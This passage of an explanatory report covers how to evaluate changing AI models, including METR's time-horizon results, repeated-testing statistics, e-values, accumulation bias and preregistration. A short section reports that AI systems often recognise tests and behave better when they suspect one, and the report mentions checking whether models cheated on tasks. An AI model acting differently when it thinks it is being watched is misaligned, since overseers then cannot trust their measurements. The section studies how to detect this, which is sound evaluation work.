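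The overall trend is more stable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, accounted for uncertainty in the human times. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If a revision multiplies all the horizons by the same number, the doubling time stays the same. METR's correction affected recent models most, so it changed the trend slightly. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut is equivalent to about six weeks of progress.

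METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes its changes easy to follow by keeping the original 2025 results next to those from version 1.1, which has more tasks, and listing each update by date, including a correction. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR added longer tasks in version 1.1 because most of the tasks behind its original results took people eight hours or less. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already described the new set as nearly saturated. In November, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far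 longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Open-ended tasks leave more room for models to improve, but they are harder to renew because METR's researchers had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves. METR's earlier tasks were scored automatically, but it still needed at least one to two weeks per model, partly because people had to fix broken tasks and check whether the model had cheated.

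### When models recognise a test

New questions don't stop models from recognising tests, which is a problem when measuring how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do. METR's progress report warns that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. Newer models tend to suspect a test more often, so a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that models' behaviour has improved or only that they recognise more tests.

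Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of cases when they don't suspect a test and in 2% when they do. These numbers are invented. The older model suspects a test in 20% of cases and the newer one in 80%:

older model: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

newer model: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The measured rate falls by more than half, although both models would misbehave equally often in ordinary use if neither suspected a test. Retesting the older model on new scenarios would not correct this, because the linking method assumes that a change of questions affects all models in the same way, and these two models differ in how often they recognise a test.

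Researchers could record how often each model mentions being tested, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. METR is considering tools that look for signs of suspicion in a model's reasoning or internal activity, and more realistic simulations, though it is unsure the simulations are feasible. It may also study how companies could track and investigate bad behaviour in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

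## False positives from testing again and again

A living evaluation can test the same claim many times, and each test may find an effect that does not exist. Suppose a new chatbot is just as good as its predecessor. A single test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 still has a 5% chance of finding a difference, which is called the false positive rate or type I error rate. The chance of at least one false positive grows with every further test, even if the researchers report everything honestly and make no other mistake.

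### How quickly false positives build up

Researchers can repeat a test by adding new data to the old and retesting the whole set, or by testing a fresh set of data each time. The table shows the chance of at least one significant result when there is no real effect.

| Number of tests | Growing data | Fresh data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
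| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The figures for growing data assume equally spaced tests. They come from Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, except the one for ten tests, which is a standard result of the same calculation. For fresh data, the chance after k tests is 1 − 0.95^k. Twelve monthly tests would therefore give:

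1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The false positive rate rises more slowly for growing data because the tests overlap. Nine-tenths of the data in the tenth test were already in the ninth, so the two usually agree. But the rate never stops rising, and a team that kept adding data and testing forever would eventually get a significant result.

A living evaluation can test a growing dataset or run a series of separate tests. The dataset grows when a team collects more comparisons between the same two snapshots every month. The tests are separate when a team checks whether each month's new model beats a fixed baseline, using new questions every time. After 12 of these monthly tests at the 5% level, the team has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the models differs from the baseline. Reusing the same questions makes the results more alike, so the chance is usually lower than 46% but still above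 5%.

Early results are also less stable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 people in each group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, which gave p = 0.042. By the end of the trial, the groups were about two and a half times as large, and the same difference of 16 successes gave p = 0.212.

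Stopping at the first significant result is called optional stopping, and it is a form of p-hacking. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of p-hacking strategies, cites a survey in which 15.6% of respondents admitted to optional stopping. Repeated testing can also produce false positives without anyone intending it. *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* simulated 100 successive tests on data with no real relationships and almost always found at least one false positive. The same can happen when separate teams test different hypotheses on the same public benchmark.

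Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests works when each test uses fresh data, but it is stricter than necessary when each test adds new data to the old. With five tests, it requires p < 0.01 each time. The statistician Stuart Pocock's method for accumulating data uses a threshold of about 0.016 and still keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

### Spending the error allowance across planned looks

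Medical statisticians had to solve this problem early, because it can be unethical to keep giving patients the worse treatment until a trial's planned end. They treat the 5% as an allowance and spend part of it at each look:

1. Before the trial, the team fixes the total amount of data and the overall false positive rate.
2. It chooses a function that sets how much of the allowance it may have spent once a share t of the data has arrived.
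3. At each look, it calculates t and sets the p-value threshold so that the new risk of a false positive equals the newly available allowance.
4. It stops if the result passes the threshold and otherwise continues. At t = 1, the whole allowance is gone.

Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed this approach, which *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out. One of their functions closely follows an older rule by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming. For an allowance of 5%, split equally between the two directions an effect could take, it is:

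allowance spent by t = 4 × [1 − Φ(2.24 / √t)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With five equally spaced looks, the function gives these thresholds:

| Share of data (t) | Allowance spent so far | p-value needed at this look |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 40% | 0.08% | 0.0008 |
| 60% | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| 80% | 2.4% | 0.022 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.042 |

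The function leaves most of the false-positive allowance for the last test, so that test is almost as easy to pass as a single planned one. Pocock's constant threshold of 0.016 makes it easier to stop early, but a final result of p = 0.03 would not count as significant.

Planned looks at the results can greatly reduce the data a study needs. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that planned to analyze its results after 25%, 50% and 75% of its 690 patients. At the first look, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the planned threshold of 0.0125, so the trial stopped.

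The looks do not have to be equally spaced, so a team could look at its data whenever a developer releases a model. But it must not choose when to look based on how promising the results are, and it must decide in advance how much data it will collect in total. A living evaluation with no planned end has no such total, so the team cannot calculate t.

### Trial sequential analysis in living reviews

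Trial sequential analysis gives a living review a total by calculating how many participants all its trials need between them. Wetterslev and colleagues, who helped develop the method, describe these steps:

1. Before the review, the authors choose the smallest effect worth detecting and the error rates they will accept.
2. They calculate how many participants a single trial would need to detect that effect.
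3. They increase this number if the trials' results differ by more than chance would explain. The result is the required information size.
4. They add the trials in date order. After each one, they divide the number of participants so far by the required size to get t.
5. They compare the combined result with the error-spending threshold for that t. A second boundary, for futility, shows when an effect of the chosen size has become unlikely.

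Their main example is the cooling of unconscious patients after cardiac arrest. Four trials together suggested that cooling reduced deaths by 17%, with a relative risk between 0.70 and 1.00 (p = 0.05). International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, during which nobody ran another randomised trial comparing it with normal temperature. But the four trials had fewer than half of the 977 participants required. The adjusted interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so cooling might have increased deaths. When a fifth trial reported, the combined result was no longer significant and touched the futility boundary.

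The example also shows the method's weaknesses. The fifth trial kept its control group at 36 °C, so it did not test cooling against no temperature control. The 17% effect came from the same four trials, although Wetterslev and colleagues recommend fixing it in a protocol beforehand. The required size also more than doubled, to 2,040, because the fifth trial made the results more varied. Critics object that the target moves, and Wetterslev and colleagues reply that this is better than having no target.

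Juul, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, set most of their choices in advance for a living review with weekly searches. They allowed a 2% false positive rate and a 10% chance of missing a real effect. The required sample size could still change, because they planned to calculate it from the death rates in the trials they found and how much those trials' results differed.

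In *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds (2010) used simulations to measure how well such corrections work. They set the average effect to zero, updated each simulated review after every study, and counted how often the last 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| | About 5 studies | About 10 studies | About 20 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
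| Studies agree, no correction | 90% | 85% | 81% |
| Studies agree, corrected | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Studies differ widely, no correction | 64% | 65% | 67% |
| Studies differ widely, corrected | 84% | 88% | 90% |

The corrected rows show one of their own methods, which starts with an assumption about how much studies usually differ. In the last two rows, the standard deviation of the true effects across studies was as large as the effect the reviews were designed to detect, and even the corrected intervals missed the true average too often. Cochrane concluded from later simulations that trial sequential analysis and the approach of Higgins and colleagues control errors equally well, so neither is likely to be fully reliable when studies differ this much. Studies in AI reviews may often differ this much because they test different models.

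### E-values

An e-value does not require a planned total. It measures evidence against the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, as the payout from a bet against it that starts with €1. The odds are fair, so the bettor cannot expect to make money if the null hypothesis is true. Formally, an e-value is a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

After each result, the bettor stakes all the winnings again, so the e-values multiply:

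Eₙ = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a lucky streak can mislead. If the null hypothesis is true, then:

P(Eₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

For a false positive rate of 5%, α is 0.05 and the threshold is 20. This works for the same reason that, in a fair casino where every gambler starts with €1 and leaves on reaching €20, at most 5% of them can reach €20. If more did, the gamblers would leave with more than 0.05 × €20 = €1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The 5% limit holds however often the researchers check their results and whenever they stop.

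Suppose a team wants to know whether a new chatbot beats the old one more than half the time. Judges compare their answers one pair at a time. The team multiplies its e-value by 1.2 when the new chatbot wins and by 0.8 when it loses. If the two are equally good, the average factor is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the e-value stays the same on average.

| Wins | Comparisons | Calculation | E-value |
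|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 1.2^60 × 0.8^40 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 150 | 1.2^90 × 0.8^60 | 20.5 |

With a 60% win rate, the e-value is too low to reject the null hypothesis after 100 comparisons but passes the threshold of 20 after 150. A single test planned for exactly 100 comparisons would have rejected at 60 wins, because equally good models produce 60 or more wins only 2.8% of the time. The e-value test needs the extra 50 comparisons because it lets the team check the results as often as it likes and always continue. If the planned test had found only 57 wins (p ≈ 0.10), the team could not have added 50 comparisons and tested again at the same threshold without raising its false positive rate.

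The factors 1.2 and 0.8 are 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, so they are the best choice if the successor's true win rate is 60%. They work badly for smaller advantages. At a true win rate of 55%, the gains and losses almost cancel, and the e-value would typically not grow. With factors of 1.1 and 0.9, it would reach 20 after about 600 comparisons. The team should therefore choose factors that suit the smallest advantage it cares about. It may change them later, but only for comparisons whose results it has not yet seen.

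Ter Schure and Grünwald (2021), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, applied the same idea to COVID-19 vaccines. The US regulator wanted evidence that a vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases, so they bet against an efficacy of 30% and in favour of 50%. In the Pfizer/BioNTech trial, 8 vaccinated people and 162 people on placebo fell ill, and the e-value reached about 118 million. In CureVac's trial, the numbers were 83 and 145, and the e-value was only 1.84. CureVac had used up its allowed false-positive rate by its final analysis, so it could not simply add data and test again. An e-value of 1.84 is weak evidence, but the next trial can add to it.

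### Accumulation bias

A reviewer who runs only one meta-analysis can still have a false positive rate well above 5%, because earlier results influence which studies exist. Other teams are more likely to repeat a study with an exciting result than one that found nothing. A reviewer who looks for topics with several studies will therefore find too many that began with a lucky result. Ter Schure, Grünwald and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* and illustrated it with an invented "gold rush" for significant findings.

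In one example, no treatment works. Researchers always follow up a significantly positive study and never follow up a significantly negative one. They follow up 10% of first studies with no significant result, and 2% of later ones. Out of 1,000 first studies, about 25 are significantly positive by chance, and all 25 get a second study. Another 950 are not significant, and 95 of those get a second study. So of the 120 first studies that get a second, 25, or 21%, are false positives, compared with 2.5% of all first studies. The problem grows as the series of studies gets longer.

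| Studies combined | False positive rate of one ordinary meta-analysis |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 53% |

Ter Schure and colleagues deliberately chose extreme follow-up rates, so the table shows how the bias arises but doesn't estimate its size in practice. AI research probably has some of this bias, since a team with a disappointing result can easily move on to the system's successor instead of repeating the study.

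Accumulation bias differs from publication bias, in which researchers leave disappointing studies unpublished. It can arise even when every study is public and individually unbiased, so publishing everything would not remove it. The bias can also make an effect look smaller than it is. If two trials agree, researchers may consider the question settled and never combine them. If a treatment works but one of two trials misses the effect, the disagreement prompts more trials and a meta-analysis that includes the misleading result.

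Adjusted p-value thresholds cannot fully correct for this, because nobody knows how researchers decide whether to run another study. Error spending assumes that only the combined result determines when a series ends. The guarantee for e-values holds however researchers decide, since a fair bet stays fair no matter why the gambler plays again. But the 5% limit applies across all topics, including those that never get a second study. If a reader looks only at topics with five studies, more than 5% of the ineffective treatments among them may still appear to work.

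### ALL-IN meta-analysis

Ter Schure and Grünwald used e-values to build a method for living reviews called ALL-IN, short for "Anytime Live and Leading INterim". Each trial has its own e-value, and the reviewers multiply them, even while the trials are still running. If the threshold is 400 and the first trial has reached 8, the e-values of the later trials must multiply to at least 50.

The first use was ALL-IN-META-BCG-CORONA, a collaboration that tested whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, also protected against COVID-19. One analysis covered healthcare workers and another elderly people. The e-value threshold was 400, which limits the false positive rate to 0.25%. This equals the chance that two separate trials, each tested at the 5% level, would both give false positives (0.05 × 0.05). A steering committee chose the trials before it knew their results, and a separate statistician handled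 the data. This was necessary because an e-value cannot correct for reviewers who pick favourable trials.

*ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, August 2026) presents a simpler version based on confidence intervals. Its 95% intervals extend about three standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual two, but they remain valid however often reviewers update them.

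They report that by the end of 2020, before any of the trials had finished, interim results from healthcare workers in South Africa and the Netherlands already supported the conclusion that there was no clinically relevant benefit. Five of the seven trials in the 2022 analysis stopped recruiting early. Disappointing results may have influenced those decisions, but the wider interval would still be valid.

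Wider intervals make it harder to rule out a benefit, as the same seven trials show. Their combined hazard ratio, which compares infection rates with and without the vaccine, was 0.98, where 1 means no difference. The ALL-IN interval runs from 0.76 to 1.27, while an ordinary interval would run from about 0.83 to 1.16. The collaboration had chosen a hazard ratio of 0.8 as the smallest benefit worth finding. The ordinary interval would rule out a benefit of that size, but the ALL-IN interval does not.

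Researchers would need (3.037/1.96)² ≈ 2.4 times as much data to make an ALL-IN interval as narrow as an ordinary one. Ter Schure and colleagues argue that the average increase is much smaller because reviewers can often stop early, but they accept that the method is inefficient when the sample size is fixed. Their example is five trials of tecovirimat, a treatment for mpox. The trials began independently of each other's results, and more were unlikely because the outbreak was over. Ordinary intervals were therefore valid, and ALL-IN would only have made them wider.

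Likewise, in AI evaluations, a bridge test that runs 100 cases once needs only an ordinary statistical test. E-values make more sense for a comparison that continues indefinitely, or for a review of studies whose timing nobody controls.

### Whether a descriptive review needs correcting

Some statisticians think a review that only describes the current evidence needs no correction. Simmonds and colleagues, as quoted by ter Schure and colleagues in 2019, accept a standard meta-analysis in such a review if the reviewers realise that later updates may change the result. Another argument is that reviewers rarely control whether anyone runs another study, so they cannot act on a stopping rule.

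The inflation may also be modest in practice. Training slides from the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a research centre at the University of York, suggest, with a question mark, that it is "not vastly elevated for most updated reviews". A review with one update has been tested twice, which gives a false positive rate of about 8%, and many living reviews are never updated.

Higgins and colleagues reply that reviewers do make decisions, for example when they recommend further research or declare a question settled. Other people seem to act on significance too. Wetterslev and colleagues found that Cochrane meta-analyses were 57% more likely to be updated when their result was not significant.

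Whether to correct for repeated testing therefore depends on how people will use the results. A web page that reports a model's accuracy each month, with its uncertainty, doesn't need a correction. But if a hospital plans to adopt the model as soon as the page shows a significant improvement, every update is a test, and the authors should make the correction.

### When the model changes midway

If a developer replaces a snapshot during a test, the false positive guarantee still holds, but for a weaker claim. Reviewers who multiply e-values from several trials are testing what ter Schure and Grünwald call a global null hypothesis, that the treatment has no effect in any of the trials. One trial with a strong result can be enough to reject it. For a chatbot that changes midway, the equivalent hypothesis is that no version beat the predecessor more than half the time.

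Suppose the first snapshot wins 70 of 100 comparisons and its replacement wins 50 of 100.

| | Wins | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| First snapshot | 70 of 100 | 432 |
| Second snapshot | 50 of 100 | 0.13 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 56 |

The combined e-value is far above 20, so the team can conclude that at least one version was better than the predecessor. But only the second version is still in use, and it shows no advantage. A good new snapshot can also take a long time to make up for the losses of an old one. Error spending and trial sequential analysis have the same problem, because they combine all the data into one result.

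The team can avoid this by starting again at €1 for each snapshot, provided it knows when the snapshot changed. But each snapshot then has a separate test, and with twelve snapshots and a threshold of 20 for each, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 46% if the tests are independent. Raising each threshold to 240 (12/0.05) would keep the overall rate at 5%. If the team doesn't know how many snapshots to expect, it can give half of the 5% allowance to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, with thresholds of 40, 80 and 160 for the first three. The tenth snapshot would then need an e-value of 20,480. In a long series, accepting a 5% rate for each snapshot and telling readers how many tests there have been may be more sensible.

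None of these methods corrects for biased data. If the judges prefer long answers and the successor writes longer ones, it will win more than half the time without being better, and its e-value will grow just as it would for a real improvement. Leaked questions have a similar effect. The team also has to count every result, because leaving out even one bad month inflates the e-value.

A low false positive rate also does not make the estimated effect size accurate. A team that stops as soon as its result passes the threshold will often stop during a lucky run, so the measured advantage tends to be too large. And each guarantee covers only the analysis the team committed to, so it fails if the team tries several prompts, models or outcomes and reports the one with the highest e-value.

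## Preregistering a study of a system that will change

A 5% false positive rate holds only for an analysis that researchers chose before seeing the results. Preregistration gives readers a dated record of that choice, but the record is harder to write when the tested system may change or disappear before the study ends. Researchers who name one exact model may lose the ability to test it, while those who register only "a leading model" can still pick whichever one gives the best result.

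### Choices that can change a result

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. Most concern the model, the prompt, the judge that grades the answers, the metric or the exclusions.

| Choice | How it can change the result | What to register |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One of several models may show an effect by luck | The exact snapshot, or a rule for choosing it |
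| Prompt | Small changes in wording can change the answers | The full text of every prompt |
| Judge | Two graders may prefer different answers | The grader, its instructions and how to settle disagreements |
| Metric | A model may win on accuracy and lose on user ratings | One main outcome |
| Exclusions | Leaving out refusals can raise a score | What counts as a valid answer and how often to retry |

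Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses to answer 10. Its accuracy is 60% if refusals count as errors and 67% if the researchers leave them out. Either rule is reasonable, but choosing between them after seeing both numbers is p-hacking.

Experiments on people are too expensive to repeat dozens of times, which limits how many versions researchers can try. But running another prompt through an LLM can take seconds and cost pennies. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment is that cheap. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and readers will see only one. Sharing the code lets others repeat the final version but doesn't reveal the discarded ones.

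Researchers could also try many prompts and models first, then preregister the version that worked. Vaccaro therefore wants them to disclose how many of each they tried. Researchers can lie about this, but honest disclosure lets readers judge how much searching took place.

### Twelve analyses of one question

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new way of prompting makes chatbots more accurate. The team has three models, two wordings of the prompt and two LLM judges, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. If the new method has no effect and each analysis has a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one looks significant depends on how correlated their results are.

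| Correlation between any two analyses | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 46% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% |

The figures are for normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair, but in real analyses the correlations vary. Two judges grading the same answers will usually agree more than two models answering the same questions, so adding a third model would probably raise the risk of a false positive more than adding a third judge. With two metrics and two exclusion rules as well, the team would have 48 analyses and up to a 91% chance of a false positive.

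Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 12 keeps the overall false-positive rate below 5%, however correlated the analyses are, but only if the team admits to running all 12. It also doesn't correct for a biased judge.

### How far such choices have moved results

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in social science, where researchers use LLMs to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. The team repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and several prompts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a true difference, at least one produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

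Those figures show what a determined researcher could achieve. An honest researcher who picked a reasonable configuration at random would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the strongest models tested and half the time with the smallest. When the p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70%. Newer models may do better, and some of the "wrong" conclusions may have been right, since human labels also contain mistakes.

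Studies that use LLMs in place of human participants vary just as much. Vaccaro tested whether LLMs show anchoring, the human tendency to base an estimate on a number seen beforehand. Combining nine models, three system prompts and several other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero (the reverse of anchoring) to above 1.

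*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) reanalysed a published study that used an LLM to simulate survey respondents. Across 66 configurations, the correlation between simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate test of 252 configurations, those that matched people well on one criterion often did poorly on another, so no configuration was an obvious default. Some of the 252 used weak models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a researcher who considered only current models might see a narrower range.

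Researchers who can't justify choosing a single configuration can register all the candidates, along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. In the example with 12 analyses, the team would publish all 12 and use the registered rule to draw its conclusion.

### Four ways to register a moving target

The plan also has to cover changes to the model itself. Researchers can do this in four main ways, which they can combine.

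| Design | What the authors fix in advance | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a snapshot | One dated build and its configuration | An up-to-date result |
| Register a selection rule | How to choose the model on or after a certain date | Control over which model they test |
| Register a master protocol | The tasks, the controls and the rules for adding and dropping models | A fixed budget and end date |
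| Register a bridge test | A small rerun on the successor, and what result would change the conclusion | Precision about the successor |

**Freezing a snapshot** is the simplest option and makes the study easiest to repeat, but a fixed model name doesn't guarantee stable answers. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to use an LLM to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and registered reliability checks that the judge had to pass first. In one, repeated rankings of the same candidates had to correlate at 0.90 or more, but they correlated at only 0.40. In another, identical requests sent a day apart had to agree at 0.99, but they agreed at 0.78. Both times, Zhu and Zhang stopped without testing their main hypothesis.

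Agreement was about the same within a day (0.805) as between days (0.800), so the disagreement probably came from ordinary variation in how the provider served the model, not from an update. Many of the candidates were also almost tied, which makes rankings unusually unstable. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's requests would have shown that neither threshold could be met. Researchers should therefore measure how much a snapshot's answers vary before they register a threshold.

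**A selection rule** keeps the study current. For example, a team could commit to testing whichever model ranks first on a named index on 1 March. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using the first eligible model released after registration. Researchers can't adjust their prompts to get a particular result from a model that doesn't exist yet.

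They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, LLMs judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the team assumed that none were. In the other, LLMs compared two days of a person's food diary and chose the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about 50% of the time. The team called a configuration "hacked" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model released, the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

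The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed on all 100 pairs of days would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A configuration that reached 53% by luck would fail on the next model 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. Many of these "hacks" may therefore have been noise that would also have disappeared with a fresh set of diaries. With 100 pairs, a one-sided significance test would require 59%. Only two diary results reached that threshold, and neither configuration reached it on the next model.

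The case for the method depends more on its logic than on these percentages. Waiting for a better model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the team's own registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations. The wait for the next eligible release is short, with a median of about 10 days from a random registration date.

A precise rule is hard to write, however. Thomas and colleagues registered "mid-tier" conversational models from four developers and excluded small and special-purpose ones. The first eligible release, Grok 4.20, came six days later. They also counted Claude Opus 4.7 as eligible, but Opus is one of Anthropic's more capable lines, so an outsider might have applied the rule differently. They recommend criteria that anyone can check, such as named model families, a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. Authors who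 register such a rule must also accept whichever model qualifies, even if few people use it.

**A master protocol** covers a series of models instead of one. Medical researchers use the same approach in platform trials, which add and drop treatments under a single set of rules. RECOVERY, a UK trial in people hospitalized with COVID-19, began in March 2020 and compared several drugs with usual care. Its main outcome was death within 28 days. In June 2020, the researchers stopped assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine because it had shown no benefit, and reported that dexamethasone, a steroid, had cut deaths among ventilated patients by about a third. They kept the trial running and added other treatments.

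An AI version would fix the tasks, grading, main outcome and control group. It would also state which new models enter and when a model leaves, for example when its developer withdraws it. Sharing a control group saves money. The Oxford study of AI health advice compared three chatbots with one control group and collected about 2,400 responses, 600 in each of its four groups. Three separate studies with groups of the same size, each with its own control group, would have needed about 3,600.

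Researchers should compare each model only with controls from the same period. Suppose 44% of the control group make the right decision in the first year and 54% in the second, because web searches have improved. A chatbot added in the second year also scores 54%. It looks 5 points better than an ordinary search when compared with equal numbers of controls from both years, who average 49%, but it is no better than that year's searches. A study with a master protocol therefore has to keep recruiting controls, which requires steady funding. Each added model also increases the chance of a false positive.

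**A registered bridge test** suits researchers who want to study one fixed version of a system but expect readers to ask about its successor. They register the main study and a small rerun on the successor, and state which result would change their conclusion. For example, they might commit to rerunning the study on the first successor released within six months of data collection, and to withdrawing a claim that "users do no better with the chatbot" if the new model's advantage is clearly above 10 percentage points. They should also name one of the two tests as primary, so that they cannot emphasise whichever turned out better.

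### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to improve AI software they have already authorised. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for a significant change. Since the law changed in December 2022, it can instead authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the planned changes without a new submission if it follows the agreed procedure.

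FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the performance they must reach
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from another type of scanner. The plan would fix the test data and the minimum accuracy, and the company could not release a version that fell short. It would still generally need a new submission for a change outside the plan, such as using the software to detect tumours.

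Evaluators could borrow all three parts by listing the model changes they expect, the checks they will run after each change, and how each change could affect their conclusion. Unlike a device company, which controls its own updates, outside researchers may not learn that a developer has changed a model, so their plan also needs a way to detect changes, such as sending the same prompts every day.

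Thomas and colleagues include the withdrawal of a model in their preregistration template but leave the rule to the authors. For a study that compares a chatbot with a control group, it might read:

> If the developer withdraws the model, or our daily check detects a change, we will stop collecting data that day. We will apply the following rules before looking at any results. If we have at least 80% of the planned responses, we will analyse them as the main result. Otherwise, we will start again with the newest general-purpose model from the same developer that costs no more than twice as much. We will recruit a full new sample, including new controls, and keep the prompts, judge and exclusions the same. We will publish the incomplete data separately, whatever they show, and will not combine them with data from the new model. If no model qualifies within 60 days, we will end the study and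 report what we have. We will post a dated amendment within seven days.

Stopping at 80% of the planned sample widens the confidence interval by about 12%. It does not raise the false positive rate, because the developer's decision, not a promising result, ended the study. This no longer holds if the researchers look at the data before deciding whether to stop or start again.

### What changed in *Frontier Lag*

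*Frontier Lag*, the audit of how far published studies trail the best available models, departed from its registered plan in many ways. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose the main deviations.

| Registered plan | What happened | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Use GPT-5.4 mini to extract data from the papers | They switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost about 7% as much per token | Almost every result depends on the new model |
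| Retrieve all matching records | A row limit stopped the first search at 76,940 records, and a second search added 35,363 | The sample moved closer to the plan |
| Repeat the tests against affordable models only | They did not run this analysis because they lacked past prices | The role of cost remains unclear |
| Test whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models | They found no clear difference and reported it | The hypothesis failed |
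| Test whether papers used a weaker model when a better one from the same family was available | They found a median gap of 12.63 points | The test could not have failed |

Changing the extraction model could have been a serious problem, because another model might classify papers differently. But Gringras and Salahshoor give a reason unrelated to the results, and they compared the new model's labels with human coders' labels. The wider search used the same terms and only removed a technical limit. The missing analysis matters more than either change, since many researchers may be unable to afford the best models and test older ones instead.

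The last test in the table could not fail. The study included a paper only if a related model with a higher score was available, which guaranteed that every gap was positive. The size of the gap also depended on which release date was used for GPT-4. Of the 4,014 papers, 2,588 paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed release dates were exactly 90 days apart, the maximum the plan allowed. With OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, one day earlier, the median gap falls to 8.54 points. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge both problems and treat the result as a description.

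They had registered three confirmatory tests. One could not fail, a second (whether the typical paper trails the best model at all) could hardly fail, and the third did fail. Preregistration kept the third result visible, but it couldn't make the other two informative. Before registering, researchers can check each hypothesis by writing down plausible data that would make it fail.

Gringras and Salahshoor also continued past two of their stopping rules. One required two human coders to agree on the main model in each paper with a kappa of at least 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An early calculation gave 0.896, but the correct figure was 0.681. They revised the coding rules without repeating the check. Zhu and Zhang followed their rules but did not answer their original question, partly because they had set the thresholds too high. A stopping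 rule needs a threshold that researchers have shown to be achievable and are willing to enforce.

Other deviations affected findings that readers might quote. The plan covered only abstracts, so the figure for how many papers give a test date (18.4%) comes from a full-text analysis added later. An LLM, directed by one of the two coders, settled disagreements that the plan had assigned to an independent reviewer. The estimated share of abstracts that generalise about AI is 52.5% with the settled labels, but 50.2% with one coder's labels and 58.6% with the other's. The paper lists all of this, so readers can take it into account, but the full register of smaller deviations is available only on request.

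### Capping changes to the product

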